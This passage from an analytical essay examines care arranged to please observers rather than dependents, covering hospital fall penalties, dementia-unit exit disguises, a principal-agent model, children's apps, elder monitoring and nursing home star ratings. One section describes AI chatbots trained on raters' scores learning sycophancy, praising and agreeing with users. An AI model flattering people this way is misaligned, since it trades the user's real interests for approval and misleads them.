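# Care and AI assistance that serve observers instead of dependents

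## Dependents, carers and observers

Many people and animals, such as frail older people in nursing homes, small children and zoo animals, depend on care that they cannot easily judge, pay for or leave. Other people choose the care, pay for it, inspect it or come to look at it, and a carer must satisfy these observers to stay in business. This does no harm when the observers want what the dependent needs and can tell whether the dependent is getting it. But observers often see only part of the care, which gives the carer a reason to put its effort into that part. The care can then come to suit the observers while the dependent does worse. Companies that train AI assistants on raters' judgements can create a similar arrangement, because the person who scores an answer may not be the person who needs it.

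Dorothy Twigg was in her 80s, living alone and walking without help, when a dizzy spell took her to an Ohio emergency room. The hospital kept her in bed for three days, with side rails and a motion alarm, and let her up only to use a bedside commode. She then needed three months of rehabilitation before she could walk and look after herself again.

Melissa Rowley, Twigg's cousin and caretaker, told the story to a reporter for KFF Health News' *‘Fear Of Falling’* (2019). She recalled her cousin protesting about the bed over the phone, and said the same sequence happened at least five times in two years. American hospitals have to report falls, but they don't usually track how often patients get up and walk. Since 2008 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, has refused to pay hospitals extra for treating injuries from falls on their wards. A later law cut payments by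 1% for the quarter of hospitals with the most falls and other hospital-acquired conditions. So hospitals lose money when patients fall, while much of the harm from muscle lost in bed comes after discharge.

Rowley's account doesn't establish that staff kept Twigg in bed because of the penalties. Nancy Foster of the American Hospital Association told the reporter that reduced mobility was a possible side effect of the policy, but that she was hearing the opposite from hospitals. Some evidence suggests otherwise. King, Pecanac and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Fall Prevention on Nurses and Care of Fall Risk Patients*, interviewed 27 nurses and nursing assistants and found that intense pressure for zero falls led them to fear falls, protect themselves and their unit, and restrict patients. The interviews show how this pressure can lead staff to restrict patients, but not how often it does.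 A more recent concept analysis, *Safe Mobility in Hospitalised Older Adults* (2025), describes the same effect of strict "zero falls" goals.

### The three roles

The dependent, or ward, is the person or animal that the care is for. The carer provides that care and may be a hospital, a nursing home, a zoo, a children's app or an AI system. An observer, or watcher, is anyone other than the dependent whose choice, payment, inspection or rating rewards the carer. Twigg was the dependent, the hospital was the carer, and Medicare was an observer that paid according to one thing it could count. A visible measure is a sign of good care that an observer can see or count, such as a low number of falls.

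Observers differ in what they can do to the carer. A purchaser chooses the carer, as a daughter does when she picks her father's nursing home. A payer funds it, perhaps without visiting. An inspector can fine it or close it. An audience, such as the visitors to a zoo, rewards it by turning up. A rater scores its output, and if the carer is an AI model, those scores can affect how it later behaves. One person may fill several of these roles (a parent who buys an app is both purchaser and payer), and a carer may answer to several observers who want different things.

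An observer, as defined here, need not be selfish. The daughter may care about her father more than about anything else. She is an observer because the home gains or loses depending on her opinion of his care, and she bases that opinion on what she can see during a visit.

### Exit and voice

Dependents might be able to correct bad care themselves. The economist Albert O. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways in which people put pressure on an organisation that is getting worse: exit, or leaving, and voice, or complaining. Customers can leave without explaining why, so managers learn from falling revenue that something is wrong, but not what. Complaints, from a quiet word to a public campaign, can give those details, but they take effort and somebody has to listen. Managers have more reason to heed a complaint from someone who could leave. But Hirschman also warned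 that easy exit can weaken voice, because people who can leave may not bother to complain.

In dependent care, the power to switch providers belongs mostly to the observer. If a daughter moves her father to another home, the first home loses a customer and may well improve in response. But it has learned what the daughter disliked, and even a market that conveys her view perfectly can leave out her father's.

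Toddlers have more voice than adults used to think. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General Comment No. 7* (2005) states that even the youngest children are entitled to express their views, and that they communicate choices and feelings in many ways long before they can talk. A toddler can push away a spoon or scream at a nursery door, but an adult has to decide what the screaming means. The toddler can't compare her nursery with one she has never attended, or connect a bad night with the afternoon's screen time. She also has no means of exit, because she has no money and someone else controls the tablet.

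Carers may physically stop people with dementia from leaving. *The Moral and Gender Implications of Measures Used to Modulate the Mobility* (Sturge, Janus and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 studies of residential dementia care, and in 24 of them the residents lived behind closed doors. Besides using keypads and alarms, homes hid exits behind murals of bookcases or aquariums, covered the bar of a fire door with cloth panels, and set up fake bus stops where staff told white lies to persuade residents to stay. The homes cite safety, which is a serious reason, because residents who wander off do get lost and some die. Yet homes often apply these measures to a whole unit, regardless of each resident's risk.

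Six early studies tested grids of tape, blinds, mirrors and murals at the exit, and all but one found that the barriers significantly affected residents' attempts to leave. *Use of the physical environment to support everyday activities* (2016) reviews these studies and asks "who is this for?" The studies counted a resident who stopped trying the door as a success, even if that resident still wanted to go outside and could no longer find the way.

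Patients lose their say in their care more gradually. In *The right to be heard*, Calabrese, Brigiano and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 Italians with mostly mild dementia, with no relatives or staff in the room. "They speak more and more to my wife," one man said of his doctors. Some participants had asked clinicians to do this because they didn't trust their own memory. Many thought it appropriate to be passed over, and many withdrew from conversations about their care. A scoping review of similar research, *I’m still here and my opinion matters* (2025), reports the same exclusion and adds that other people dismiss patients' accounts of their own experience as unreliable. The interviews come from a small volunteer sample, so they can't show how common this is, but they give a reason to doubt that a patient's silence means the care is good. King's study of 20 older hospital patients, *Perceptions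 of Care Among Older Adults Identified as Fall Risk* (2020), gives another: many passively accepted limits on their movement while believing that moving less would harm them.

Complaining can also be dangerous for someone who has to stay. *They Make You Pay* (Long Term Care Community Coalition, 2023) draws on 100 American inspection reports about fear of retaliation in nursing homes. The title comes from a resident who told an inspector that staff punished complaints by delaying care or sabotaging meals. She then asked the inspector to come back later because staff were lingering at the door. *A Bridge Over Scary Water* (Caspi, 2024) cites a finding that 23% of nursing home residents worry about retaliation when they raise concerns, though the underlying studies date from 2007 and 2011.

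Questionnaires only partly solve the problem, because they tend to miss the people least able to speak for themselves. In a trial of bed alarms on 18 Melbourne hospital wards, Pu, Stephen and colleagues identified 2,522 patients to survey but got no answers from 509, who were either away from their beds or had reduced cognitive capacity (*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, 2025).

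A zoo animal can't leave or say what it wants, and its behaviour reveals a preference only where the enclosure offers an alternative. When one zoo moved several species to new enclosures, crested macaques and Malayan tapirs had somewhere to go out of public view for the first time. According to *Island Life* (2022), they used it, and visitors saw less of them. Sun bears at first spent more time on view than before, and orangutans didn't change. Nobody could have learned any of this from the old enclosures, where the macaques and tapirs had little choice about being seen. Refusal is also informative. The welfare assessment tool in *Developing and validating a holistic welfare assessment tool for zoo-housed great apes* (2026) treats a chimpanzee's decision to stay out of a training session as an exercise of control over its own life.

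### What counts as the dependent's interest

The claim that care serves the observer instead of the dependent requires some idea of what serving the dependent would mean. It could mean at least three things, and care can do one without doing the others.

The simplest is the expressed wish, meaning what the dependent asks for or reaches for now. In medical ethics, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* reports a rough consensus that doctors must ultimately defer to patients who have the capacity to make their own treatment decisions. Capacity depends on the decision, so someone who can no longer weigh up a complicated operation may still be able to decide when to go to bed.

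A second standard is what the dependent would want if informed and able to think the matter through. The law applies a version of this, called substituted judgment, to patients who have lost capacity. A stand-in tries to reconstruct the decision the patient would have made. The third standard is best interests, or what would actually be good for the dependent. On the orthodox legal view, the stand-in should follow the patient's written instructions if there are any, otherwise reconstruct the patient's judgment from past values, and turn to best interests only where that is impossible. For people who have never had capacity, including young children, this view leaves only best interests.

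A child who can't understand a treatment may still care a great deal about painting or dancing, and a decent judgement of her interests has to take that into account. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child likewise treats a child's best interests as a primary consideration and asks adults to give the child's views weight according to age and maturity.

Dependents' expressed wishes often conflict with their best interests. Animals with unlimited food can become obese, so *Assessment of Welfare in Zoo Animals* (2018) recommends balancing what an animal chooses against long-term harm. *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* (2019), a review of welfare research, also notes that animals do not necessarily choose what is best for their health. A preference for an item also does not prove that an animal suffers without it.

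A harder conflict is between a person's earlier wishes and her present ones. Suppose a woman who prizes her intellect writes that nobody should prolong her life if she develops dementia. She develops it, forgets that she ever minded, and enjoys gardening and music. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave authority to her earlier self because only that self was capable of autonomy. Agnieszka Jaworska replied that a person who still values things, such as her ties to her family, keeps her authority even if she needs help to act on those values. Others argue that a decision made now can affect only the present and the future, so past interests should not influence it. The dispute is unresolved, but an account of whom a carer serves is needed in the meantime.

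An observer is therefore not always wrong to overrule a wish. A nurse who stops an unsteady, confused patient from getting up alone may be doing what the patient would want. It depends on whether the nurse's reason concerns the patient. The nurses in King and colleagues' study said they were partly protecting themselves and their unit, and that reason would apply equally to a patient who could walk safely.

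The safety reason also needs to be checked against evidence. In the Melbourne trial, Pu and colleagues compared wards' ordinary use of bed alarms with reduced use and with none. Reduced use narrowly passed their test for being no worse. The upper confidence limit was 2.00 extra falls per 1,000 occupied bed days, and the largest increase they would tolerate was 2. For wards told to eliminate alarms, the limit was 3.68, so the trial could not show whether eliminating them was no worse than ordinary use. Managers and clinicians set the tolerable increase by majority vote, and had to weigh falls against staff time, money and patients' sleep; patients might have chosen a different number.

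### Why effort moves to what the observer can see

A carer's effort can shift away from the dependent and toward what observers can see, even if the carer isn't callous. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed that ordinary incentives cause this shift whenever a job has several parts and only some of them are measurable. Their leading example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

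The model has an agent, who does the work, and a principal, who hires the agent and gets the benefit, such as a builder remodelling a house and the homeowner. The builder spends time t₁ on things that nobody can measure, such as attention to detail, and t₂ on things that somebody can, such as finishing on schedule. The burden on the builder depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂, so time spent on one part takes time away from the other. The builder will willingly work up to a certain amount without a bonus. The homeowner pays a fixed wage plus a bonus at rate α on the measured part. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the unmeasured part is essential, so if t₁ is zero, the job is worthless to the homeowner even if it finishes on schedule.

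The best bonus rate is then zero. With α = 0, the builder has no stake in how the hours are divided and will follow the homeowner's wishes. With any positive α, an hour on the schedule earns money and an hour on detail earns none, so t₁ falls to zero, and so does the value of the job. A negative α fails as well, because the builder then neglects the schedule and works less overall. The result holds even without risk aversion, which was the usual explanation for weak incentives. It does assume that the neglected part is essential. More generally, the harder some parts of a job are to measure, the weaker the case for rewarding the others.

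The homeowner in this example lives in the house, so she suffers from the bad workmanship herself and has a reason to drop the bonus. If one person pays and another lives there, the payer sees that the job was finished on time but doesn't live under the leaking roof that would make her reconsider. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's setting, a sensible principal designs the contract to avoid this distortion, but in dependent care it can last for years while everyone with power over the carer is satisfied.

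For example, a carer might have 10 hours to divide between visible care, v, and hidden care, h. The dependent gains √v + √h. Each extra hour of one kind adds less than the hour before, so the dependent does best with five hours of each. The observer's score is √v + p√h, where p is the fraction of hidden care's value that the observer detects. A carer that wants the highest score divides the hours so that a little more time on either kind would add equally to the score. This happens when 1/(2√v) = p/(2√h), or h = p²v.

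| p | Visible hours | Hidden hours | Score, against an even split | Dependent's benefit, against an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | no change | no change |
| 0.8 | 6.1 | 3.9 | +0.6% | −0.6% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | +5.4% | −5.1% |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | +29.2% | −22.6% |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | +41.4% | −29.3% |

If the observer notices 80% of the value of hidden care, the dependent loses almost nothing. Even at p = 0.5, where hidden care has fallen from five hours to two, the dependent loses only about 5%. The loss becomes serious when the observer notices almost none of the hidden care, which is also when the score improves most. At p = 0.1, care looks 29% better to the observer, who then has every reason to recommend the place.

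The exact percentages come from the square roots and aren't empirical estimates. The example also understates the benefit of incentives by fixing the total at 10 hours, since rewards may make a carer work harder. The dependent would break even if the reward raised the total to 11.1 hours at p = 0.5, or to 16.7 hours at p = 0.1. So rewarding visible care can leave a dependent better off, provided that the observer sees a reasonable share of the rest. This matters for judging schemes such as nursing home star ratings, which may both increase carers' effort and shift it toward visible care.

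The model implies two remedies, which are to weaken the reward for visible care or to raise p by making hidden care visible. Barbara King studied an attempt at the second remedy in 2015, on a 26-bed hospital unit in the American Midwest where nurses encouraged patients to get out of bed and recorded how often and how far they walked. KFF Health News reported that walking increased. Because the nurses both encouraged and recorded walking, it's hard to say how much the recording contributed. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a bonus for the measured tasks can't draw time away from the others.

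### How this differs from flattery

A related problem, which AI researchers call sycophancy, is easy to confuse with this one. An AI chatbot whose users rate its answers may learn to agree with them and praise their work, because people like agreement and praise. Here the user and the rater are the same person, and the conflict is between what she approves of now and what will benefit her later. For example, a man who is told that his business plan is brilliant may rate the answer highly and later lose his savings on the business.

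A user flattered by a chatbot does eventually find out. He can then change his rating, complain, or switch to another chatbot, so he has both voice and exit, though late. Collecting ratings after some months instead of on the spot would therefore reveal some of the harm. When someone else does the rating, the same delay may reveal nothing. A daughter who is asked about her father's care in March and again in October will still report only on the part she can see. Educating users helps against flattery for a similar reason, but it does little for a dependent whose opinion was never included in the score.

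The two problems can also occur together. A nursing home that tells a daughter she was wise to choose it is flattering an observer, and her father suffers if she is satisfied and so doesn't look more closely. With AI systems, the difference between the two problems depends on who rates the outputs in preference training, which adjusts a model so that its outputs score well with raters. The raters may or may not be the people who will have to live with the answers.

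## Products that families choose for children and older people

Families buy many products and services for relatives who have little say in the choice. A father downloads a counting game for his four-year-old. A daughter tours an assisted living facility, where older people rent apartments and get help with daily tasks, and moves her mother in. Neither the father nor the daughter will use what they chose, so both may struggle to tell whether they chose well.

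### What the buyer can't check

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann described this problem in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) and called it contract failure. A market works for buyers who can compare products before they pay, agree with the seller on what they will get, and find out afterwards whether they got it. If they can't find out, the seller can charge the full price and deliver less. The clearest case is a donor who pays a charity to feed people abroad and never meets the people it is meant to feed. Hansmann used contract failure to explain why nonprofits exist. A nonprofit may not distribute its profits to the people who run it, so they gain less by cheating, and buyers have a reason to trust them. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a recent law review article, calls this the leading economic theory of why nonprofits exist.

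A daughter is better placed than the donor to judge the care, because she can visit, taste the food and ask her mother how things are going. Replying to a critic who had written about nursing homes and summer camps, Hansmann stressed that contract failure is much weaker for the services that nonprofits typically sell than for those that donors fund.

Scholars also dispute whether nonprofit status solves the problem. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) argues that managers who can't pocket the profits can still cheat by working less. It also argues that if buyers can't tell good quality from bad, the market price falls until every provider, nonprofit or not, offers only the lowest quality. That conclusion seems too strong for family purchases, because the buyer can usually see some of what she is buying, which gives sellers a reason to compete on what she can see.

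Suppose a mother worries that her son is falling behind in arithmetic. She can't watch him learn, and months may pass before his schoolwork shows whether an app has helped. The app's developer could run a trial, but trials are slow and expensive, and most parents would never read the results. It is cheaper to label the app educational, fill the screenshots with numbers and smiling animals, and follow each answer with applause that a parent can hear from across the room. A competitor who spends the same money on better lessons gains nothing unless parents can tell that the lessons are better.

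A developer can also sell relief from worry. A mother who uses an app to see where her son is, or what he has typed, can tell right away whether she feels better informed, but she may never find out whether the app makes him safer.

### Apps that developers call educational

Many parents trust apps that are labeled educational. Meyer, Zosh and colleagues (2021), in *How educational are “educational” apps for young children*, cite interviews in which parents were confident that children learn from such apps, possibly better than from hands-on toys. To see whether this confidence was justified, the researchers examined 124 apps: 50 from the top of Google Play's education listings, 50 from the top of Apple's, and the 24 that preschoolers in a separate study played most.

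Two researchers played each app for about 20 minutes and scored it from 0 to 3 on four "pillars" drawn from research on how children learn:

- Active learning is about whether the child has to think. An app that let a child tap the screen to hear the alphabet scored 0. A building game in which she had to work out why a piece wouldn't fit scored 3.
- Engagement is about whether effects and rewards support the lesson or distract from it. In *Sweet Baby Girl Daycare*, coins and stars flew across the screen with a "cha-ching" after each step of a simple cooking task.
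- Meaningful learning is about whether the content connects with the child's own life.
- Social interaction is about whether the app encourages play with another person, or has characters who respond to what the child does.

Apps could score up to 12, and Meyer and colleagues classed a score of 4 or less as lower quality. Of the 124 apps, 72 (58%) were lower quality. Only seven scored above 8, and none scored above 10.

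Paid apps scored somewhat better. Half of them fell below the line, against 64% of free apps, though that gap could easily be chance (p = 0.14). The average totals differed more clearly, at 5.32 for paid apps and 4.31 for free ones. Most of that difference came from the engagement pillar, where free apps lost marks for adverts and showy rewards. A parent who downloads a free app may not be the developer's main customer. If advertisers fund the app, the developer earns money by drawing the child's attention away from counting.

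Three of the free apps came from PBS Kids, the children's service of the nonprofit American public broadcaster. They averaged higher than the other free apps on every pillar except active learning. Hansmann's theory would predict something like this, but three apps are far too few to test it.

The scores measure the design of the apps, not what children learned, so a child might learn to count perfectly well from an app that scored 4. The researchers were observers too. They chose their cut-offs from the range of designs in the sample, without evidence on how much children learn from apps above and below them, and they didn't account for the age of the intended player.

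Other evidence suggests that parents have trouble picking out the good apps. An article on Medical Xpress (2021) describes earlier research on Google Play apps labelled educational, in which researchers rated the apps' educational potential lower than users did. It also describes a later assessment of 44 of the most popular apps for children up to five, most of which scored low.

A review of 50 studies of maths apps for the first three years of school found that 90% of the studies reported some benefit. Children learned most when the app adapted to them and explained why an answer was right or wrong. Few of the 25 top-rated maths apps had these features, so parents' ratings are not a reliable guide to which apps have the most useful features.

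Parents also have little research to go on. *Learning apps at home prepare children for school* points out that researchers have evaluated only a few of the apps on the market. The apps that researchers build for their own studies can be quite different from commercial ones. Those in *Digital Compensation* (2026), a study of how the home learning environment affects what children get from learning apps, had no background music, flashing images or pop-ups, but they rewarded correct answers with stars, balloons and cheering. Meyer and colleagues' scheme takes marks off an app that does too much of this, though they also call for more research on when rewards help and when they distract.

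In Penn State's *Top educational apps for children might not be as beneficial as promised*, study co-author Jennifer Zosh advises parents to play the apps with their children and talk about what is happening. A parent who does this for ten minutes may notice that her son is tapping at random until the stars appear.

### Apps for controlling a child's phone

Parental control apps let a parent limit, filter or monitor what a child does on a phone or tablet. Parents often have good reason to worry, since children do meet bullies, fraudsters and predatory adults online. But these apps are unusual products because the child whose phone has one may want it to fail.

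Children sometimes review the products their families choose for them. For *Safety vs. Surveillance*, Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2018) collected 29,272 Google Play reviews and found 736 that children aged 8 to 19 had written about 37 apps. Of the children's reviews, 76% gave one star. Their average was 1.79 stars out of five, compared with 3.66 for the remaining reviews, which presumably came from parents.

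Among one- and two-star reviews, 35% complained that the app was too restrictive and 23% that it invaded the child's privacy. Another 14% accused parents of using software to avoid a conversation. One child couldn't open a homework website, and another wrote that the filter "wouldn't let me look up puppies". A 15-year-old, whose phone worked for only an hour a day, feared that friends would feel deserted.

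About a fifth of the children gave three stars or more, and many of them described benefits. Some had been unable to put their phones down and were glad of the limits, and one credited an app with a better maths grade. Another could press a panic button if her mother wasn't at the bus stop. These reviewers often liked features that helped them manage themselves. But Ghosh and colleagues cite an earlier count of the features in such apps, which found that 89% supported control by parents and 11% supported self-regulation by teenagers.

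The reviews don't establish that developers serve parents at children's expense. People who post reviews tend to have strong feelings, and children who barely notice an app probably don't write about it. The way the researchers identified children adds another bias. They searched for phrases such as "my mom" and then read the whole collection for reviews written from a child's point of view. A child has more reason to mention her mother when she is angry with her. On the other hand, any child who wrote only "worst app ever" was counted among the presumed parents and lowered their average. These two errors work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

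A later analysis of 29,272 reviews of 52 parental control apps found that parents' and children's reviews differed enough for a computer program to tell them apart, and it described tensions between the two groups. Ghosh and colleagues collected the same number of reviews, so this looks like a second study of the same material. It supports their reading of the reviews, but it can't show whether families who never post reviews feel the same way.

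Even a perfectly representative survey wouldn't settle whether children's complaints show harm, because a child can hate a rule that is good for her. The 15-year-old objects to what the parent was trying to do, and the parent may be right about the hour a day. But the child who can't reach the homework website has found a fault that the parent would presumably also want to fix. Complaints like the second are evidence of harm by the parent's own standard, and a developer who reads only parents' reviews may miss them.

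Parents and children can't see some of the harms of parental control apps. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (Maier, Tanczer and Klausner, 2025) compared 20 of these apps from Google Play with 20 "sideloaded" ones, which parents install from outside the official stores. Of the sideloaded apps, three sent sensitive data without encryption, half had no privacy policy, and eight matched technical indicators of stalkerware, software for secretly monitoring someone else's device. Apps from the official stores aren't always safe either. Maier and colleagues cite an earlier study of Android parental control apps in which 72% shared data with third parties without saying so in their privacy policies.

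A parent can't see any of this on the app's dashboard, so a developer who spends money on encryption gets little credit for it. Concealment, however, can be a selling point. The sideloaded apps tended to hide themselves on the device, which suits a parent whose child would otherwise remove the app, but a child can't object to monitoring she doesn't know about. According to research that Maier and colleagues review, some spyware vendors stopped advertising to people with "cheating partners" after an American criminal case in 2014 and emphasised monitoring children and employees instead. A vendor can change its advertising in this way without making the software any better for children.

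Other companies advertise peace of mind to parents. AirDroid, which sells a parental control app, quotes a reviewer on its website as saying the app "can put parents’ minds at ease". That may well be true, and the relief may be worth paying for, but a parent can't tell from it whether her child is safer.

### Monitoring an older parent at home

Adult children can now buy similar products for their parents, and some American states pay for them through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Here the person being observed is an adult who may be perfectly able to decide for herself.

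Berridge and Wetle (2019), in *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology*, interviewed 18 women who lived alone and received home-delivered meals, along with adult children of 10 of them. The women were 77 on average and had several chronic conditions, but the meals service had referred only clients with no sign of dementia. The researchers interviewed everyone separately and asked about three technologies: a device that tracks location outside the home, sensors that record activity inside it, and a camera that runs all day. Among the 10 pairs, these were the numbers open to using each one, now or later:

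| Technology | Mothers | Adult children |
|---|---|---|
| Location tracking | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Home activity sensors | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 24-hour camera | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Whenever a mother and her adult child disagreed about a device, the child wanted it and the mother didn't. They hardly differed over location tracking, which some mothers liked because someone could find them if they fell or had trouble outside. They disagreed most about the camera, which the mothers found the most invasive. One child said, "My mother would hate that, and I would love it."

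Mothers and children described privacy in much the same terms but disagreed about how much of it the devices would take away. Three of the children were already considering a camera and said it would have no effect on their mothers' privacy, but their mothers strongly opposed cameras because of privacy. One woman worried that she could no longer sneak forbidden food from the refrigerator. A majority had some concern about keeping romantic relationships private, and one of them told the interviewer that she was in love.

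The children also underestimated what their mothers could understand. All 10 predicted that their mother wouldn't understand the devices' basic function, but every mother could explain all three devices in her own words. Seven children thought it unimportant that their mother understand fully, and nine were confident that they could talk her into accepting monitoring. If they are right, a company needs to convince only the child, and a mother's eventual agreement is weak evidence that she wanted the product.

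The study is small, and Berridge and Wetle didn't intend the counts as estimates for older people in general. All the older participants were women, and nearly everyone was white. None of them were using the devices, and people can get used to a sensor or come to resent it more. The sample also left out people with dementia, for whom the safety argument is strongest. Some older people do want to be monitored. Recent research on home sensors that record no images found that older adults were interested in them, and more willing to have them after a change in their health or living arrangements.

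Families can choose something between a camera and no monitoring at all. In *Privacy vs. Awareness*, Li, Zong and colleagues (2023) designed a display that shows adult children where a parent has been moving around the home, and compared it with raw video. A daughter could see that her mother had got up and gone to the kitchen, but not what she took from the refrigerator. The display still reveals things her mother might prefer to keep to herself, but much less than a camera would.

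### Selling assisted living to sons and daughters

Assisted living is a bigger purchase and harder to reverse. In her foreword to Baum's *Assisted Living for Our Parents* (2007), Carol Levine, who directed a research project on family caregivers in New York, writes that facilities market themselves to adult children. The websites she sampled advertised an "elegant lobby", "beautiful views" and "superb food". She also notes that the promise of "aging in place", or staying on as one's needs grow, may appeal to both parents and children.

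Her sample was informal, and the features on her list also benefit residents. A resident eats in the dining room every day and may enjoy the view more than her daughter does. But a daughter who can judge the lobby within a minute of visiting can't judge how the staff will treat her mother if her mother has a stroke three years later.

Few buyers could be better equipped to choose than Daniel Baum, a law professor who had negotiated complex contracts and published books on retirement and the nursing home industry. He and his 89-year-old mother, Ida, chose an expensive nonprofit facility, which he hoped would bring them both "security and peace of mind". He later reproached himself for missing the fine points of the contract. Her stay went fairly smoothly while she was healthy, but Baum says that residents lost control over major parts of their lives, including their money, long before they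 lost the capacity to make decisions.

This is one son's account, and he says that grief colours it and that other families have had better experiences. It still illustrates contract failure in a place where expertise and nonprofit status might have prevented it. Baum could see the apartment before he signed, but neither he nor his mother could inspect the care she would need at the end of her life, because it didn't exist yet.

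### Telling protection from reassurance

Sales and star ratings can't show whether these products protect dependents, because a worried parent might buy and praise an app that only calmed her down as readily as one that kept her child safe. Researchers would have to measure the child's safety and the parent's worry separately.

A trial could randomly assign some families a filter that blocks dangerous contacts and others the same filter plus a feed of the child's messages. If the feed made parents calmer and more willing to pay, but children in both groups came to harm equally often, parents would mainly be buying reassurance. The feed would be protecting children if parents used it to catch predatory adults early, even if many children gave it one star. Parental control apps already vary enough to make such comparisons realistic. Researchers who examined 58 leading Android apps found differences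 in how finely parents can set the controls, how much the app tells the child, and whether it helps parents and children talk to each other.

Data on harm would have to come from an independent record of the dependent's outcomes, one that the carer doesn't write. An app company's count of "threats blocked" wouldn't qualify, because the company decides what counts as a threat. School records and confidential interviews with the children would be better.

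It is much easier to show that a product reassures parents than that it protects children. Suppose that 2% of children suffer some serious online harm each year and that an app halves the risk. A trial would need about 2,300 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of statistical significance. If the same app reduced parents' worry by half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, about 63 parents in each group would be enough. The 2% is made up, but the contrast is likely to hold because serious harms are rare and worry is common. A company could therefore have sound evidence that its product calms parents long before anyone knew whether it protected children.

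Reassuring a family can still benefit the dependent. One child in Ghosh and colleagues' collection of reviews gave an app five stars because the child wouldn't have had a tablet without it. A calmer parent may allow more freedom, so a fair trial would also record where children could go and what they could do. Reassurance may also help an older woman stay in her home if her family would otherwise press her to leave.

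To evaluate home monitoring, researchers could measure how long a woman lies on the floor after a fall before help arrives. They would also need to know whether she stops doing things she enjoys because someone might be watching. *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* (Berridge et al., 2022) defines control as a person's continuing ability to decide whether information about her is collected, what is collected, and who sees it. That definition suggests a simple check, giving her a switch for the camera. If she knows how to turn it off, can do so without alerting her daughter, and leaves it on for months, she probably values it. If she turns it off whenever she is alone in the kitchen, she probably dislikes being watched there, which her daughter couldn't have learned from the footage.

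## Nursing homes under ratings and inspections

A daughter choosing a nursing home gets more help than a mother choosing an app. The American government inspects almost every nursing home, collects data on staff and residents, and publishes ratings of one to five stars. Nursing homes are therefore a good test of whether official observers can make up for what families can't see.

### How a home earns its stars

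The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, introduced star ratings for nursing homes in 2008. CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023) explains how the overall rating combines separate ratings for health inspections, staffing and quality measures.

Inspections count most toward a nursing home's rating. About once a year, a team of state inspectors spends several days in the home and cites it for any breach of federal standards. Each citation adds points, and fewer points are better. An isolated lapse that could have caused more than minimal harm adds 4 points, while a widespread and immediate danger to residents adds at least 150. Complaints that inspectors confirm add points too. CMS then ranks the homes within each state, giving five stars to the best tenth and one star to the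 worst fifth. Since July 2025, under CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025), the rating has used the last two annual inspections instead of the last three, with 75% of the weight on the more recent one.

CMS bases the staffing rating on payroll records that homes submit every quarter. It calculates the nursing hours per resident, adjusts them for how much care the residents need, and gives extra points for low staff turnover.

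The 2023 guide lists 15 quality measures, mostly outcomes such as the share of residents with pressure ulcers. CMS calculates five, including hospital admissions, from insurance claims. The other ten come from the Minimum Data Set, a standard assessment that the home's own staff fill in for each resident. Under the guide's weights, those ten account for about 59% of the points a home can earn on quality measures.

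CMS combines the three ratings in steps:

1. Start with the inspection stars.
2. Add a star if staffing has five stars, or subtract one if it has one star.
3. Add a star if the quality measures have five stars, or subtract one if they have one star.

The overall rating can't go above five stars or below one, and a home with one inspection star can gain only one more. CMS has changed several inputs to the rating since 2023, but *CMS updates five-star QM rating thresholds in July 2026 refresh* (2026), a note from the accounting firm Plante Moran, indicates that the last step of the calculation still works this way. A home can lose an overall star if its quality measures rating drops from five stars to four, or from two to one.

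Suppose a home has three inspection stars. Accurate data would give it 310 staffing points and 1,450 quality-measure points, just short of the 320 and 1,523 that the 2023 guide requires for five stars. The manager overstates nursing hours enough to move the home up one tenth in the national ranking, which adds 10 staffing points. She also leaves most serious falls out of the assessments, which moves the home from the worst fifth of homes to the best and adds 80 quality-measure points.

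| | Accurate data | Flattering data |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 3 stars | 3 stars |
| Staffing | 310 points, 4 stars | 320 points, 5 stars |
| Quality measures | 1,450 points, 4 stars | 1,530 points, 5 stars |
| Overall rating | 3 stars | 5 stars |

The residents get the same care in both columns. Misreporting staffing is riskier than leaving out falls, because CMS audits payroll data and cuts a home to one staffing star for three months if the hours don't match. But a home that honestly earns five stars for staffing already has four overall, and it can reach five just by leaving falls out of its reports.

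### Who uses the stars

CMS's *Five-Star Quality Rating System* describes the stars as a way for consumers, families and caregivers to compare homes. It also warns that no rating can cover everything that matters, and suggests that a nearby home may be better than a higher-rated one far away, because family visits improve residents' lives and their care.

Other observers use the stars too. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) cites evidence that ratings affect where health professionals refer patients, which homes insurers include in their networks, and how regulators allocate funding. Many hospitals keep a list of preferred nursing homes, and a trade article by Connole reports that most homes need at least three stars to get on it. A home that drops from three stars to two may therefore lose patients whose families never looked at the website. Ohio's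 Medicaid programme also uses one of the quality measures in setting incentive payments.

CMS periodically raises the thresholds for quality-measure stars by half of the average improvement since the last change, according to *CMS Updates Five-Star Technical User’s Guide for July 2026 Refresh* (2026), a notice from the nursing homes' trade association, AHCA/NCAL. This keeps ratings from rising until every home has five stars. But an honest home whose numbers stay the same can lose a star if other homes improve theirs, whether through better care or better paperwork.

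### Falls that homes leave out

A nursing home resident who breaks a hip usually goes to hospital, and the hospital bills Medicare. That bill is an independent record of the injury, and the hospital has no obvious stake in the home's star rating.

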